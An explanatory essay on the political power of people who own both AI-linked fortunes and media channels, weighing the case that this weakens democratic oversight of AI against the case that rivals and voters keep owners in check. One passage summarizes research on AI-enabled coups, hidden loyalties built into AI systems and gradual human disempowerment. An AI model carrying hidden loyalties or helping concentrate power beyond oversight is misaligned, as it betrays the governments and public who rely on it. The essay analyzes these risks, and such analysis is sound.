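# The political power of AI fortunes whose owners also control media channels

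## Who owns both AI companies and media channels

Several of the world's richest people hold large stakes in companies that build or supply AI and also own television networks, newspapers, social media platforms or chatbots. Larry Ellison, whose company Oracle rents out computers to run AI, backed his son David's purchases of CBS and CNN. Elon Musk controls the social network X and the chatbot Grok. Mark Zuckerberg runs Facebook and Instagram, Google's founders control YouTube, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon owns the *Washington Post*. William Randolph Hearst and Lord Beaverbrook ran newspaper empires a century ago, and both sat in their countries' legislatures. Today's owners also have companies that make a technology governments are still deciding how to regulate, and the public follows that debate partly through channels these owners control.

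Some critics see this combined ownership as a threat to elections and AI regulation. Others trust voters and rival outlets to keep such owners in check, and still others think the owners need governments more than governments need them.

### Terms

An AI fortune is personal or family wealth that comes largely from companies that build AI or supply its chips, cloud computing or finance. A media channel is any service through which many people get news or opinion, including broadcasters, newspapers, social media platforms and AI assistants (chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok). Counting assistants considerably increases the number of companies that own a channel, adding OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

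Democratic oversight of AI is the ability of voters, legislatures, regulators, courts and a free press to examine AI companies and set binding rules for them. California's SB 53, for example, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, required the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Regulators can also demand answers under powers they already have. That same month, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, to explain how they check the effects of companion chatbots on children. In August 2025, Reuters, which belongs to none of the owners discussed here, published passages from an internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Media owners can influence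 press scrutiny more directly than other kinds of oversight, because they can reassign a reporter without lobbying or winning a vote.

In American campaign finance, a super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Super PACs date from two 2010 court decisions, *Citizens United* and *SpeechNow.org*, and must disclose their donors. Dark money is election spending by groups, usually nonprofits, that do not have to disclose their donors. A nonprofit can also give to a super PAC, which then reports the nonprofit's name but not the names of the nonprofit's donors. The AI industry's best-known super PAC is Leading the Future, which the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman helped launch in August 2025.

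### Stakes, votes and control

A founder can control a company while owning a small part of it if the company issues two classes of shares. SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026), which registered the stock of Musk's rocket company for sale in May, lists one vote for each Class A share and ten for each Class B share. If a founder holds all the Class B shares, and these make up a fraction *b* of all shares, the founder has 10*b* votes against 1 − *b* for everyone else. That is a majority once *b* passes one eleventh, or about 9 percent. Zuckerberg holds roughly 13.5 percent of the shares in Meta, the parent of Facebook, and nearly all of his are ten-vote shares. He therefore has about 61 percent of the votes, or 135 against 86.5 for every 100 shares.

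SpaceX went further than Meta by letting its Class B holders elect a majority of the board by themselves. Musk therefore keeps control of the board for as long as he holds most of the Class B votes, even if his share of all votes falls below half.

Newspaper families used dual-class shares long before Silicon Valley founders did. The Ochs-Sulzberger family keeps control of the *New York Times* through a special class of shares, and *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces Anthropic's plan for its own listing to the *Times* as well as to the two founders. Anthropic's filing creates five classes of common stock and offers one to the public. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the vote on most questions, while a separate trust elects most of the board. A family can use such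 shares to protect editors from impatient investors, and a founder can use them to protect himself, so the structure alone is not enough to predict how an owner will behave.

Wealth estimates change weekly and differ between magazines. The net worths below are *Forbes* estimates from early December 2026, reported in Noveliana's *10 Orang Terkaya di Dunia Desember 2026, Jensen Huang Terdepak* (2026), with two exceptions. Zuckerberg's is from the annual *Forbes* list of March, reported in Scripps News' *Forbes 2026 World's Billionaires List is here* (2026). Ellison's is Bloomberg's estimate from late November, reported in Burleigh's *Oracle's Larry Ellison has fallen from the top 10 richest billionaires* (2026).

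| Owner | Media channels | Degree of control, and since when | Net worth | Origin of the wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellison family | CBS and CNN, through Skydance | Voting control: CBS since August 2025, CNN since 6 October 2026 | $139bn (Larry Ellison) | Databases, then cloud computing for AI |
| Ellison family | TikTok in the US, through Oracle | Minority stake of 15 percent, held by Oracle since January 2026 | as above | as above |
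| Elon Musk | X and Grok, through SpaceX | Voting control; X since October 2022 | $890bn | Cars, rockets and satellites |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Facebook, Instagram, Threads, WhatsApp, Meta AI | Voting control, about 61 percent | $222bn (March) | Advertising |
| Larry Page and Sergey Brin | YouTube, Google Search, Gemini | Joint voting control of Alphabet, a little over half; YouTube since 2006 | $244bn and $225bn | Advertising |
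| Jeff Bezos | *Washington Post* | Sole owner since 2013 | $377bn | Retail and cloud computing |
| Rodolphe Saadé (France) | BFM TV, RMC, *La Provence*, *La Tribune* | Control through his family's shipping group, from 2022 on | Outside the top ten | Shipping |
| Xavier Niel (France) | *Le Monde*, *Nice-Matin* | Bought into *Le Monde* in 2010; has moved his shares to an independence fund | Outside the top ten | Telecoms |
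| OpenAI | ChatGPT; TBPN, an online talk show | Owned by the company itself; TBPN since April 2026 | Not a person | AI |

### The Ellisons, CBS, CNN and TikTok

Larry Ellison co-founded Oracle in 1977 as a database company and still owns about 40 percent of it. The BBC's *Move over, Murdochs* put his fortune at about $370 billion in September 2025, double what it had been a year earlier, as Oracle took a leading part in building the data centers that AI needs. His son David founded the film studio Skydance in 2010. In August 2025 Skydance bought Paramount, the owner of CBS, for $8 billion with the help of his father's money (Coacci, 2025, *Meet Larry Ellison, the 81-year-old tech billionaire-turned-media mogul*).

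Fourteen months later, on 6 October 2026, Paramount closed its takeover of CNN's parent, Warner Bros. Discovery, and the merged company took the name Skydance. The price was $81 billion, or nearly $111 billion with debt (ABC News, *Paramount and Warner Bros are now one Hollywood giant*, 2026). Larry Ellison promised to back billions of dollars of the equity (Fischer, *Paramount closes historic $110B deal for Warner Bros. Discovery to create Skydance*, 2026). Sovereign wealth funds from the Middle East put in billions more, and the Federal Communications Commission, the US broadcasting regulator, let the company exceed the usual limit on foreign ownership to take their money. Paramount also raised $52 billion in new debt. The merged company owes $87.5 billion, according to the rating agency Fitch, so its lenders have a say in how long it can run a newsroom at a loss, whereas Bezos owns the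 *Post* outright and has no such lenders there.

The Ellisons nonetheless clearly control both newsrooms. Skydance's announcement, *Paramount Completes Acquisition of Warner Bros. Discovery*, names David Ellison as chairman and chief executive. The public can buy only Class B stock, which carries no vote under the 2025 Paramount deal. The voting shares went to the Ellisons and a junior partner, the investment firm RedBird Capital. The heads of CNN and CBS News report separately to Ellison and his co-chief executive, Ynon Kreiz, according to KSL's *Paramount wraps up mega Warner Bros merger to create Hollywood powerhouse Skydance*.

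In July, a dozen Democratic state attorneys general had sued to stop the merger. In the September settlement, Ellison agreed to set up a board to protect the editorial independence of CBS and CNN. Experts quoted by KSL expect the board to be "toothless". Fischer found that at least one of the attorneys general had wanted the company to sell both networks.

Larry Ellison and his son David are separate political actors. Larry is a large Republican donor and an ally of President Donald Trump, while the BBC found that David's recorded donations in 2024 had gone to Democrats. David has authority over news, but the money is largely his father's. The definition of an AI fortune covers family as well as personal wealth because family finance connects the two men.

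The Ellison family's ownership of TikTok is weaker than headlines imply. Oracle stored American users' data for the app before the deal. In October 2025, while a White House plan to separate TikTok's US business from its Chinese parent, ByteDance, was still being worked out, Coacci reported that Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX would together hold around 45 percent. When the venture began work in January 2026, each of the three held 15 percent and ByteDance kept just under 20 percent. Ellison owns 40 percent of Oracle, so his economic interest in the venture is about 6 percent, which is too little for him to direct it.

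Oracle's contract with the venture may give it more influence over TikTok than its shares do. The venture uses American data to retrain TikTok's feed algorithm, which chooses and orders the posts each user sees, and keeps the algorithm in Oracle's cloud. This could let Oracle learn a great deal about how the feed works, and perhaps affect it, without winning a shareholder vote. The venture's smaller investors include the family offices of Niel and of Michael Dell, whose company sells servers for AI.

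### The other owners

Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in October 2022 and renamed it X. He merged it into his AI company, xAI, in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX therefore owns a rocket business, a satellite internet service, a social network and an AI assistant that draws on the network's posts. Its registration form lists its industry as computer programming and data processing. CBS News' *SpaceX plans biggest stock market debut ever*, a June report on a listing meant to raise up to $75 billion, described Musk as on course to become the first trillionaire. The Ellisons owned CBS News by then, so the report is an example of one of these owners' channels covering another owner.

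Tesla, Musk's car company, may merge with SpaceX, but the deal is unsettled. Noveliana reported on 3 December that the two would complete a merger by the end of the month. But Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, told shareholders that day that the companies had not yet agreed on terms, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026). Her account is safer to rely on because, as chair, she is in a position to know. Any deal would also need the support of more than half of Tesla's outstanding shares. Musk controls X and Grok whether or not the companies merge.

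Zuckerberg, Page and Brin, unlike the Ellisons, built or bought their channels as the core of their business. They did not have to acquire a newsroom. Their platforms carry other people's reporting, and their power over it comes from ranking it. Each company also offers the same users an AI assistant, so a person can now read a news story on Google's search page, watch it on YouTube and ask Gemini about it without leaving Google's services.

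Bezos has complete authority over the *Washington Post* but only large influence over Amazon, the company that produces his wealth. He bought the newspaper in 2013 for $250 million of his own money, not Amazon's, and owns all of it. Amazon has a single class of shares, and he holds less than a tenth of them.

In France, media owners have moved into AI. Saadé heads CMA CGM, one of the world's largest container shipping lines, which bought the news channel BFM TV and the radio station RMC in 2024. Niel made his money in telecoms. In November 2023 the two men and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, put up about €300 million for Kyutai, a nonprofit AI laboratory in Paris. Niel was also an early investor in Mistral, France's leading AI company, and Saadé has a €100 million contract with it. Neither man has an AI fortune in the strict sense, but both have the same reasons as the Americans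 to care how the state regulates AI.

In OpenAI's case, the company rather than an individual owns the media channel. In April 2026 it bought TBPN, a daily online show on which technology executives give interviews about their industry, and promised the hosts editorial independence. TBPN's audience is tiny compared with CNN's, but it includes many of the investors and founders whose opinions OpenAI cares about.

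### Fortunes that AI made and fortunes that it enlarged

The American billionaires in the table first grew rich from databases, online shopping, advertising, cars and rockets, and AI then raised the value of what they already had. *Forbes* put Bezos's fortune at $224 billion in March 2026 and $377 billion in early December. Noveliana attributed the latest rise to Amazon's shares and noted that revenue at Amazon's cloud business had grown 39 percent in the third quarter, to $45.98 billion. The cloud business sells computing to AI companies and other customers, so outsiders can't tell exactly how much of that gain came from AI. Page's and Brin's fortunes each fell about 5 percent over the same nine months.

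Ellison comes closest to having an AI fortune. In September 2025 he was briefly the richest person in the world, with $393 billion. By late November 2026 he had $139 billion, a fall of almost two thirds, which Burleigh blamed on investors' worries about Oracle's spending on AI infrastructure, its debt and its negative cash flow. The BBC reported that his wealth had doubled to $370 billion in the year to September 2025, so he must have had about $185 billion before the boom, more than he has now.

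Ellison's wealth still depends on AI. OpenAI agreed in September 2025 to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over five years, and the rating agency S&P estimates that OpenAI accounts for about half of Oracle's $638 billion order book, according to *Forbes* (2026), the Russian newspaper Kommersant's summary of the magazine's figures and S&P's warning. If OpenAI had trouble paying, Ellison's fortune would shrink at once, but his family would still have CBS and CNN as long as Skydance's lenders stayed patient.

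The fortunes that come most directly from AI mostly belong to people who own no news outlet. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which designs AI chips, had $154 billion in March and has since dropped out of the *Forbes* top ten. Michael Dell's wealth nearly doubled in a year to $262 billion, then fell to $176 billion by late November. His only media holding is a small stake in TikTok. Anthropic's founders control an AI assistant but no news outlet. How much that assistant matters politically depends on whether assistants sway opinion as news outlets and social media feeds might.

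### Four routes from fortune to power

Owners can spend money on politics without using a media channel. Musk spent roughly $290 million on the 2024 US elections, most of it through his own super PAC. US law limits what a donor may give to a candidate, but not independent spending or how much of their own money candidates spend on their campaigns.

Owners can control a channel by choosing its editors, setting the rules of its feed, or writing the instructions its AI assistant follows. Bari Weiss became editor-in-chief of CBS News in 2025, after David Ellison took over, and lawmakers have since accused Ellison of tailoring its coverage to favor Trump. Ellison's partner Gerry Cardinale of RedBird had said of the news operation, "There's no way we're going to try to influence it." Both sides can point to decisions at CBS, but neither has shown that any viewer voted differently as a result, which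 is much harder to measure.

An owner can also take office. Silvio Berlusconi, who owned Italy's largest private television group, became prime minister in 1994, within months of founding a party. Appointment is quicker than election. Musk led the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort in the first months of 2025 without being elected. He cannot become president because he is a naturalized citizen.

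The last route is a bargain with politicians already in office. Owners want mergers cleared, contracts signed and rules softened, while politicians want friendly coverage, so either side may gain more from the bargain. Paramount paid $16 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over a CBS interview weeks before federal regulators approved the 2025 Paramount deal. David Ellison has said that Skydance had no part in the settlement. The Ellisons could also bargain over Oracle's sales of data services to governments and the broadcast licenses of CBS's own stations, which need renewal from the Federal Communications Commission.

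## The case that owning both wealth and media endangers oversight of AI

Critics of combined ownership worry most about a self-reinforcing process that Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, called the "Medici vicious circle", after the bankers who came to rule Renaissance Florence. In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017), he objected that economists usually leave politics out and describe companies as competing under rules they take as given. But some companies have larger revenues than many national governments, and they can also influence the rules.

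When a company or family is so rich that government decisions can make or cost it billions, it spends some of its money on donations and lobbying. Politicians respond with a merger approval, a contract, a lower tax or a law that keeps competitors out. These favors raise or protect its profits, which pay for more donations and lobbying.

The cycle in which wealth and political power reinforce each other continues only if a dollar spent on politics brings back more than a dollar. Zingales presented it as a risk whose size depends on conditions outside the market. For example, strict limits on donations could stop it early.

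### Where a media channel enters

The circle can work without a newspaper or a television network, but owning one makes influence cheaper. A donor has to buy airtime at every election to reach voters, while a network's owner already has an audience. Under the press exemption in US campaign-finance law, a media outlet's news and commentary do not count as election spending, so an owner can favor a candidate every night without filing a report.

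The saving is smaller than it looks, because the owner has to buy the channel first. Tashman and Rice (2025), of the campaign group Americans for Tax Fairness, found that the hundred billionaire families who gave the most to the 2024 federal elections together gave $2.6 billion. The $81 billion price of Warner Bros. Discovery is about thirty-one times that. But Skydance still has the company and could sell it, so the influence costs only what the channel loses while the owner holds it, which may be nothing if the channel makes money.

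Media ownership also hides influence. Anyone can look up Musk's super PAC donations in federal records, but if an editor drops a story because she guesses the owner would dislike it, no record shows why, and the owner may never have asked her to.

Critics also worry that the families who receive favors from politicians may own the newsrooms whose reporters would investigate those favors. Press scrutiny matters a good deal for AI because it can take effect before regulators act, as it did with Meta's chatbot rules.

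Liberal Currents' *Welcome to Gilded Age 2.0* applies the argument to the Ellisons, who build data centers and deal with the government while controlling two newsrooms that should cover both activities. That claim follows from who owns what. The essay also describes TikTok as spreading stories that the family's news outlets have approved. This goes well beyond the evidence, because nobody has shown that Oracle uses its technical role at the app to choose posts. The essay concedes that it simplifies how power works.

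### Who holds the view, and on what evidence

Oxfam, the international anti-poverty charity, made the broadest version of the case in January 2026 in *Resisting the Rule of the Rich* (Maitland, Taneja and colleagues, 2026). It argues that the super-rich turn wealth into power by paying for campaigns, owning media and taking office themselves. It adds that media owners are moving into AI while lobbying for light regulation of it, and it expects trust in the press to suffer.

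The best-known figure used to make this case is that billionaires are over 4,000 times more likely than ordinary people to hold political office. Oxfam's methods note, *Resisting the Rule of the Super-Rich* (2026), shows the calculation. In 2023, 74 of 2,072 billionaires held a national executive or legislative post, or 3.57 percent. (The note's text gives 2,027 billionaires, which hardly changes the answer.) The world has about 51,800 such posts for 6.07 billion people aged 15 and over, or 0.0009 percent. Dividing the first share by the second gives 4,180.

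The arithmetic is correct, but it is weak evidence for the circle because comparing any small, well-connected group with every adult on Earth would produce a large ratio. The count also includes appointed posts in autocracies, and Maitland and colleagues note that billionaire politicians are more common there than in democracies. It sensibly leaves out people who became billionaires after taking office, because their fortunes may have come from the job. It would be more useful to compare billionaires who own a media channel with billionaires who don't.

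Oxfam's figure for campaign money, one dollar in every six spent on the 2024 federal elections, comes from Tashman and Rice. They used federal records of contributions of $3,300 or more to add up each family's giving, including gifts from companies the family controls, such as Koch Industries. They left out Amazon and Apple because no family has a majority of either. More than 80 percent of the money went to super PACs. About 70 percent supported Republicans and 23 percent Democrats. The count misses dark money, which may affect the partisan split because two dozen dark money groups gave super PACs over $1 billion, two thirds of it to liberal-leaning committees.

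Other counts differ because they cover different people. Tashman and Rice chose the hundred families that gave the most, while the *Washington Post* chose the hundred richest Americans. *Post* reporter Beth Reinhard said on SCETV, South Carolina's public broadcaster, that this group gave just over $1 billion in 2024, or one in every 13 election dollars, up from $46 million in 2004. The *New York Times* counted 300 billionaires and their close relatives, who gave about $3 billion according to NationofChange's *How 300 billionaires poured $3 billion into the 2024 elections* (2026). In all three counts, a few hundred people supply a large share of the money. Bezos, one of the richest Americans, owned the *Post* when it published its count, so at least one such owner's newsroom does report on billionaires' election money.

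Large donations do not prove that donors get what they want. Maitland and colleagues offer two relevant findings. In a large sample of US policies, those the rich supported had a 45 percent chance of becoming law, compared with 18 percent for those they opposed. This is only a correlation, since the policies may differ in other ways. The second finding, from a study of Congress, is that legislators' votes move back toward their party's line after a top donor dies. That shift would be hard to explain by politics alone, because the timing of donors' deaths does not depend on how legislators are about to vote.

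The companies linked to the ten richest men spent $88 million on federal lobbying in 2024, according to Oxfam, compared with $55 million for all trade unions. About $75 million of that came from the companies of Musk, Ellison, Zuckerberg, Bezos, Page and Brin, the six Americans who have both AI wealth and media channels. These companies also lobby on many issues besides AI, so the total reflects their capacity to influence AI law more than their effort to do so.

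Oxfam found that seven of the ten largest media companies had a billionaire holding more than 10 percent. Warner Bros. Discovery was one of the other three, and the Ellisons bought it a year later. Maitland and colleagues also cite the World Press Freedom Index, in which most respondents in half the countries and territories covered reported that owners "always" or "often" limited editorial independence. This is evidence that owners interfere, but it doesn't show whether readers change their minds as a result.

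*The AI Industry's Influence Operation*, published by the Washington election-law group Campaign Legal Center on September 29, 2026, focuses on AI companies and their investors. The group argues that their political spending, over $180 million for the midterms, helps decide who can run a viable campaign and what winners do in office, and drowns out ordinary voters. It sees the cryptocurrency industry's earlier spending as the model for this spending. Most of the donors it names, including Greg Brockman and Marc Andreessen, own no television network or newspaper, so the study supports the argument about money more than the one about media.

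Members of both parties in Congress hold this view. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sees "a concentration of capital, information, and political power without precedent" in a handful of companies, according to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026). Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, told voters that big technology companies have "too much power over our economy, our society, and our democracy". Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, held "Fighting Oligarchy" rallies across the country in 2025, and in December of that year he called for a halt to new data centers so that democracy could catch up with AI. Of the three, Hawley comes closest to the argument about media channels, because he mentions information.

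### What AI adds to the argument

William Randolph Hearst had money, newspapers and a seat in Congress, and American democracy survived him. Those who think AI fortunes are more dangerous need to explain why. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) was an early attempt, warning that AI could give corporations so much control over politics that citizens would have no say. Later writers have been more specific about how this could happen.

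*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains why very fast growth can widen a small lead. Suppose two companies follow the same growth curve and one is a year ahead. If both grow at a steady 10 percent a year, the leader is always 10 percent larger. If the growth rate keeps rising, the percentage gap widens. For example, suppose a company's size is 1 divided by the number of years left before some date. Ten years before the date, the leader's size is 1/9 and the follower's is 1/10, a gap of 11 percent. Two years before it, their sizes are 1 and 1/2, so the leader is twice as large.

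AI fortunes have not followed such a curve so far, and Ellison's has fallen. The more modest claim, that the early gains go to a few people, has support well outside the campaign groups. Larry Fink, who runs the investment firm BlackRock, said at Davos in January 2026 that the early gains were going to the owners of models, data and infrastructure, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *The great power gap*.

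AI companies also write many of the rules for their own products. Brookings points out that social media companies became "pseudo-governments" by doing the same, and that several of them now build AI. A developer decides what its model will refuse to do, and may use its strongest models internally before outsiders know they exist. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises the possibility that such companies will gain abilities once confined to states, such as advanced cyberweapons, without the checks that democratic states face. An owner who also has an assistant or a news network can influence how the public hears about the company's decisions.

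The most far-reaching claim is that the powerful will need other people less. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways in which people keep institutions working for them. They can act deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and they also have influence because economies and states cannot run without their labor. Wages take about 60 percent of US national income, and consumers, who mostly live on wages, account for about 70 percent of spending. If AI did most of the work, strikes would lose their force, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens. Companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and opinion in favor of replacing more workers, which would make them richer still. This is the circle Zingales describes, but without the need for people's labor, which is one of the main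 checks on it.

Kulveit and colleagues, however, worry less about billionaires than about people in general, owners included, handing power to AI systems that nobody can oversee. Their scenario also depends on AI improving without interruption, an assumption that *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies in its critique of such accounts.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a would-be dictator has always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, and that AI could do their work instead. The head of an AI company might build hidden loyalties into systems that the government then buys, or keep the most capable models for a small group. Owning CNN would add little to such a plan, but a press that can investigate AI companies would be one way to discover it in time.

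### The argument as premises

Set out in order, the argument has seven premises that evidence could support or undermine, and one value judgment.

1. People with AI fortunes want different rules for AI than the public does. Lobbying records and polls can test this, though the owners do not all want the same rules.
2. They use their media channels to get those rules, or their employees do it to please them. The evidence would be editorial decisions, changes to a feed algorithm, or the instructions given to an AI assistant.
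3. This changes how enough people vote, or what they find out, to affect policy. Researchers can measure the effect on votes by comparing people who receive a channel with similar people who don't. Stories that never appear are much harder to count.
4. Rival outlets, skeptical audiences and courts do not cancel the effect.
5. Owners get more from politicians than politicians get from them. Merger approvals count in favor of this premise, and threats that make owners change their coverage count against it.
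6. What owners gain pays for more influence in the next round. Without this there may be an unfair advantage, but there is no circle. Testing it would take years of data on the same owners.
7. AI makes the circle turn faster or weakens the checks that used to stop it. This is partly a forecast, and present evidence can only say whether it has begun.
8. Voters and legislatures should control AI even if its owners would sometimes decide better. No study can settle this.

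Together these points lead to the conclusion that combined ownership weakens democratic oversight of AI, and weakens it more over time. The argument does not depend on owned outlets changing many votes. An owner who could not change any votes might still keep a story about an AI company's safety failures off two networks while a legislature was debating AI legislation. Whether that would matter depends on how many other newsrooms could get the story.

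## The case that voters, rival owners and free-speech law keep owners in check

If one network suppresses a story about an AI company, another can run it. Skeptics of the vicious circle think similar checks limit political influence in general, because other rich people push back against an ambitious owner, audiences go elsewhere, and voters punish the politicians the owner supports. Many skeptics add that a government with the power to limit owners would be more dangerous than the owners.

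### Rich people who disagree

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, grants that the rich have more influence than most citizens. In his book *Why Democracy Needs the Rich* (2026), he argues that journalists, professors, entertainers and officials also have more influence than most, and that the rich offset them. He told Northwestern Pritzker Law that equal influence is "a fantasy". He thinks the other groups lean heavily left, while the rich hold a wide range of opinions. Some donors to school reform, for example, pay for vouchers, some for charter schools and some for ordinary public schools. In an interview with City Journal (2026), he praised Musk's purchase of Twitter and the Paramount takeover that brought Bari Weiss to CBS, because both broke what he sees as a left-wing near-monopoly.

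McGinnis also points out that new technology keeps changing who is richest, and that about two thirds of the *Forbes* 400 built their own businesses. Ellison's losses fit this account. But a founder whose shares carry ten votes each can drop down the rich list and still control his channel.

Owners' efforts cancel out only if they put similar sums on opposite sides of the same question, and in 2024 they did not. By Tashman and Rice's count, the hundred families gave Republicans about $1.2 billion more than Democrats. Even if all the dark money missing from that count came from the same families, the gap would still be about $900 million.

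The 2026 midterms also support the skeptics' case. According to *The billionaires who spent, won and lost the most at the midterms* (Cameron, 2026), twenty people put more than $2 billion into federal races, and most billionaire money favored Republicans, yet Democrats won both chambers. Billionaires backing Democrats gave too little to cancel out that advantage, so it was voters who overcame it. Nobody knows how many more seats Republicans would have lost without the billionaires' support.

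Critics reply that rivals may disagree about everything except the rules for their own industry. Suppose one owner gives $100 million to Republicans and another gives $100 million to Democrats, and both want light regulation of AI. Their gifts cancel out in the contest between the parties, but together they put $200 million behind light regulation, and whichever party wins has an incentive to please a donor who wants it.

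AI money was divided in 2026, however. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that when most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs had backed lost, the rival group Public First celebrated "a crushing blow" to the industry's fight against regulation. Taxes on wealth may unite the rich more reliably. *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a California measure to tax billionaires' wealth once at 5 percent was trailing the day after the election, even as several billionaires' candidates lost. Perhaps the rich do better when they agree, or perhaps voters disliked the tax.

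### Audiences that notice slant

*Competition and Truth in the Market for News* (2008), by the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, explains when competition should keep news honest. Competition has to change what outlets gain by reporting honestly, because more outlets do not necessarily mean more truth. Ten newspapers that reprint the same wire story add nothing to one, and a single diligent monopolist could consult every source.

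Rival owners can make it more expensive to suppress a damaging story. Gentzkow and Shapiro simplify a model by Timothy Besley and Andrea Prat in which *N* outlets all have the same story and someone offers to pay them to drop it. If one outlet refused while the others accepted, it would have an exclusive worth *R* in revenue, so each outlet must be paid at least *R*. Suppressing the story therefore costs at least *N* × *R*, and happens only if the person paying values it that much. If an exclusive is worth $5 million, silencing four outlets costs at least $20 million and silencing ten costs at least $50 million.

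Besley and Prat wrote about governments, but an AI company trying to hide a safety failure would have to pay the same bribes. Common ownership lowers the total cost. If one of ten outlets buys another, the company has nine owners to pay, or eight if the merged owner already wants the story buried. By this reasoning, the merger of CBS and CNN made suppression somewhat cheaper, though still costly as long as other newsrooms could get the story. The argument is weaker for threats than for bribes, because a severe enough threat can silence any number of outlets without being carried out.

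Competition also exposes outlets that miss or omit stories. Suppose some outlets always find the news, while others find it only if they pay for reporting, and readers can't tell which kind they have. Without competitors, an outlet of the second kind loses nothing by skipping a story, because readers can't tell that it missed anything. If a rival prints the story, readers notice the omission and trust the outlet less. Facing such a rival, the outlet pays for the reporting as long as that costs less than the damage to its reputation.

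Competition from other media has both pushed CBS to air a story and exposed an error in its reporting. In 2004 CBS held back photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib after the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked it to wait. It broadcast them when it learned that Seymour Hersh was about to publish some in the *New Yorker*. Later that year, conservative bloggers showed that CBS had used forged documents in a report on George W. Bush's military service, and other networks spread the news. "If everything was owned by CBS, we might not have seen this response," Shapiro said in Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle*.

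The bloggers did not need many readers, because a small outlet can check a large one if others repeat what it finds. Gentzkow and Shapiro call two outlets competitors in the information market if they cover the same events and at least some people learn what both report. The *Boston Globe* and the *Los Angeles Times* compete in this sense, although few people choose between them when buying a paper.

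The model also shows when competition fails:

- **Readers want the slant.** People who follow a partisan commentator for entertainment will not leave when a rival shows that he omits things. More outlets can even make matters worse, because each reader can find one that never contradicts him.
- **Readers see only one source.** Rivals' reports may never reach them, unless their own outlet eventually gives in and covers the story.
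- **Every owner has the same interest.** Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed that the truth will reach someone who hears all sides if, whatever the facts are, at least one source gains from revealing them. If no source does, adding more sources does not help.
- **The distortion is hard to prove.** Competition punishes a forged document more easily than a misleading emphasis.

In *Media Bias and Reputation* (2005), Gentzkow and Shapiro predict less bias when audiences receive independent evidence of what happened. Such evidence is particularly hard to get for coverage of AI. Anyone can check a weather forecast the next day, but a company may keep its tests of an unreleased model private.

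The model also assumes that an outlet suffers when it loses its readers' trust, but an owner with an AI fortune may not care. Bezos bought the *Washington Post* for less than 0.1% of his present wealth, so he could absorb losses that would force an ordinary publisher to change course.

Gentzkow and Shapiro doubted that the United States needed stricter national limits on media ownership. Their study of American newspapers had found no detectable effect of an owner's identity on slant, and even Richard Nixon had failed to keep the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, out of the press. They were more worried about local news. They asked mayors' offices in 40 cities how many independent outlets regularly attended press conferences. The smallest cities typically reported four or five, and larger ones about ten. Counting the newsrooms that assign reporters to AI companies would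 similarly be a better guide to AI oversight than counting all news outlets.

Leaving a social network is also harder than changing the television channel, as some Italians did when public television's news moved to the right under Berlusconi. Someone who leaves Facebook or X loses contact with everyone who stays. Even if a group of friends would all prefer another platform, each may wait for the others to go first. A network's owner can therefore annoy users a good deal before they leave. Rivals also find slant harder to expose in a feed than on a front page, because each user sees different posts.

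### Backlash against visible money

Voters may turn against an owner because he spends so much. The political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee make a broader version of this argument in their book *Billionaire Backlash* (2026). Most people vaguely sense that large companies get their way, but they rarely act on it. A scandal makes many of them angry about the same thing at once, and a politician or campaigner with a bill ready can then push it through.

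Technology companies lost the fight over the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, for example, even though they had far more lobbyists than their opponents. Prospect's *A right good scandal* (2026) reports that on June 2, 2013, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the bill complained of more than 3,000 amendments, about 80 percent of them from outside the EU. Four days later, the first stories appeared from Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance and the technology companies' part in it. In March 2014, only ten members voted against the law.

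Culpepper and Lee also ran experiments in surveys of nearly 70,000 people in six countries, which they described to Grossmann in *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* (2026). Participants who read published articles about real corporate scandals supported regulation more than those who did not. To Lee's surprise, stories about individual victims raised support no more than plain accounts of what a company had done. These experiments can show that a story changes opinions, but not that a legislature will act on those opinions.

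Scandals do not always provoke a backlash strong enough to restrain owners. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, 31 percent of Democrats blamed a lack of regulation, compared with 14 percent of Republicans. The gap was wider between Democrats who first heard the news from a left-leaning outlet, at 42 percent, and Republicans who first heard it from a right-leaning one, at 12 percent. People choose their news, so the outlets may not have caused all of the difference. But if outlets do shape how audiences explain a scandal, an owner can weaken a backlash without hiding any facts. Culpepper and Lee concede that billionaires can now "sow immediate doubt" about scandals that would once have restrained them.

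*Prospect*'s reviewer wonders whether shared outrage still occurs, since the book's best examples are at least ten years old. California's privacy law is a newer example, passed in 2018 after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data. When technology companies tried to weaken it, the property developer Alastair Mactaggart put a stronger version on the 2020 ballot, with a clause that let legislators strengthen the law but not weaken it. About 56 percent of voters approved.

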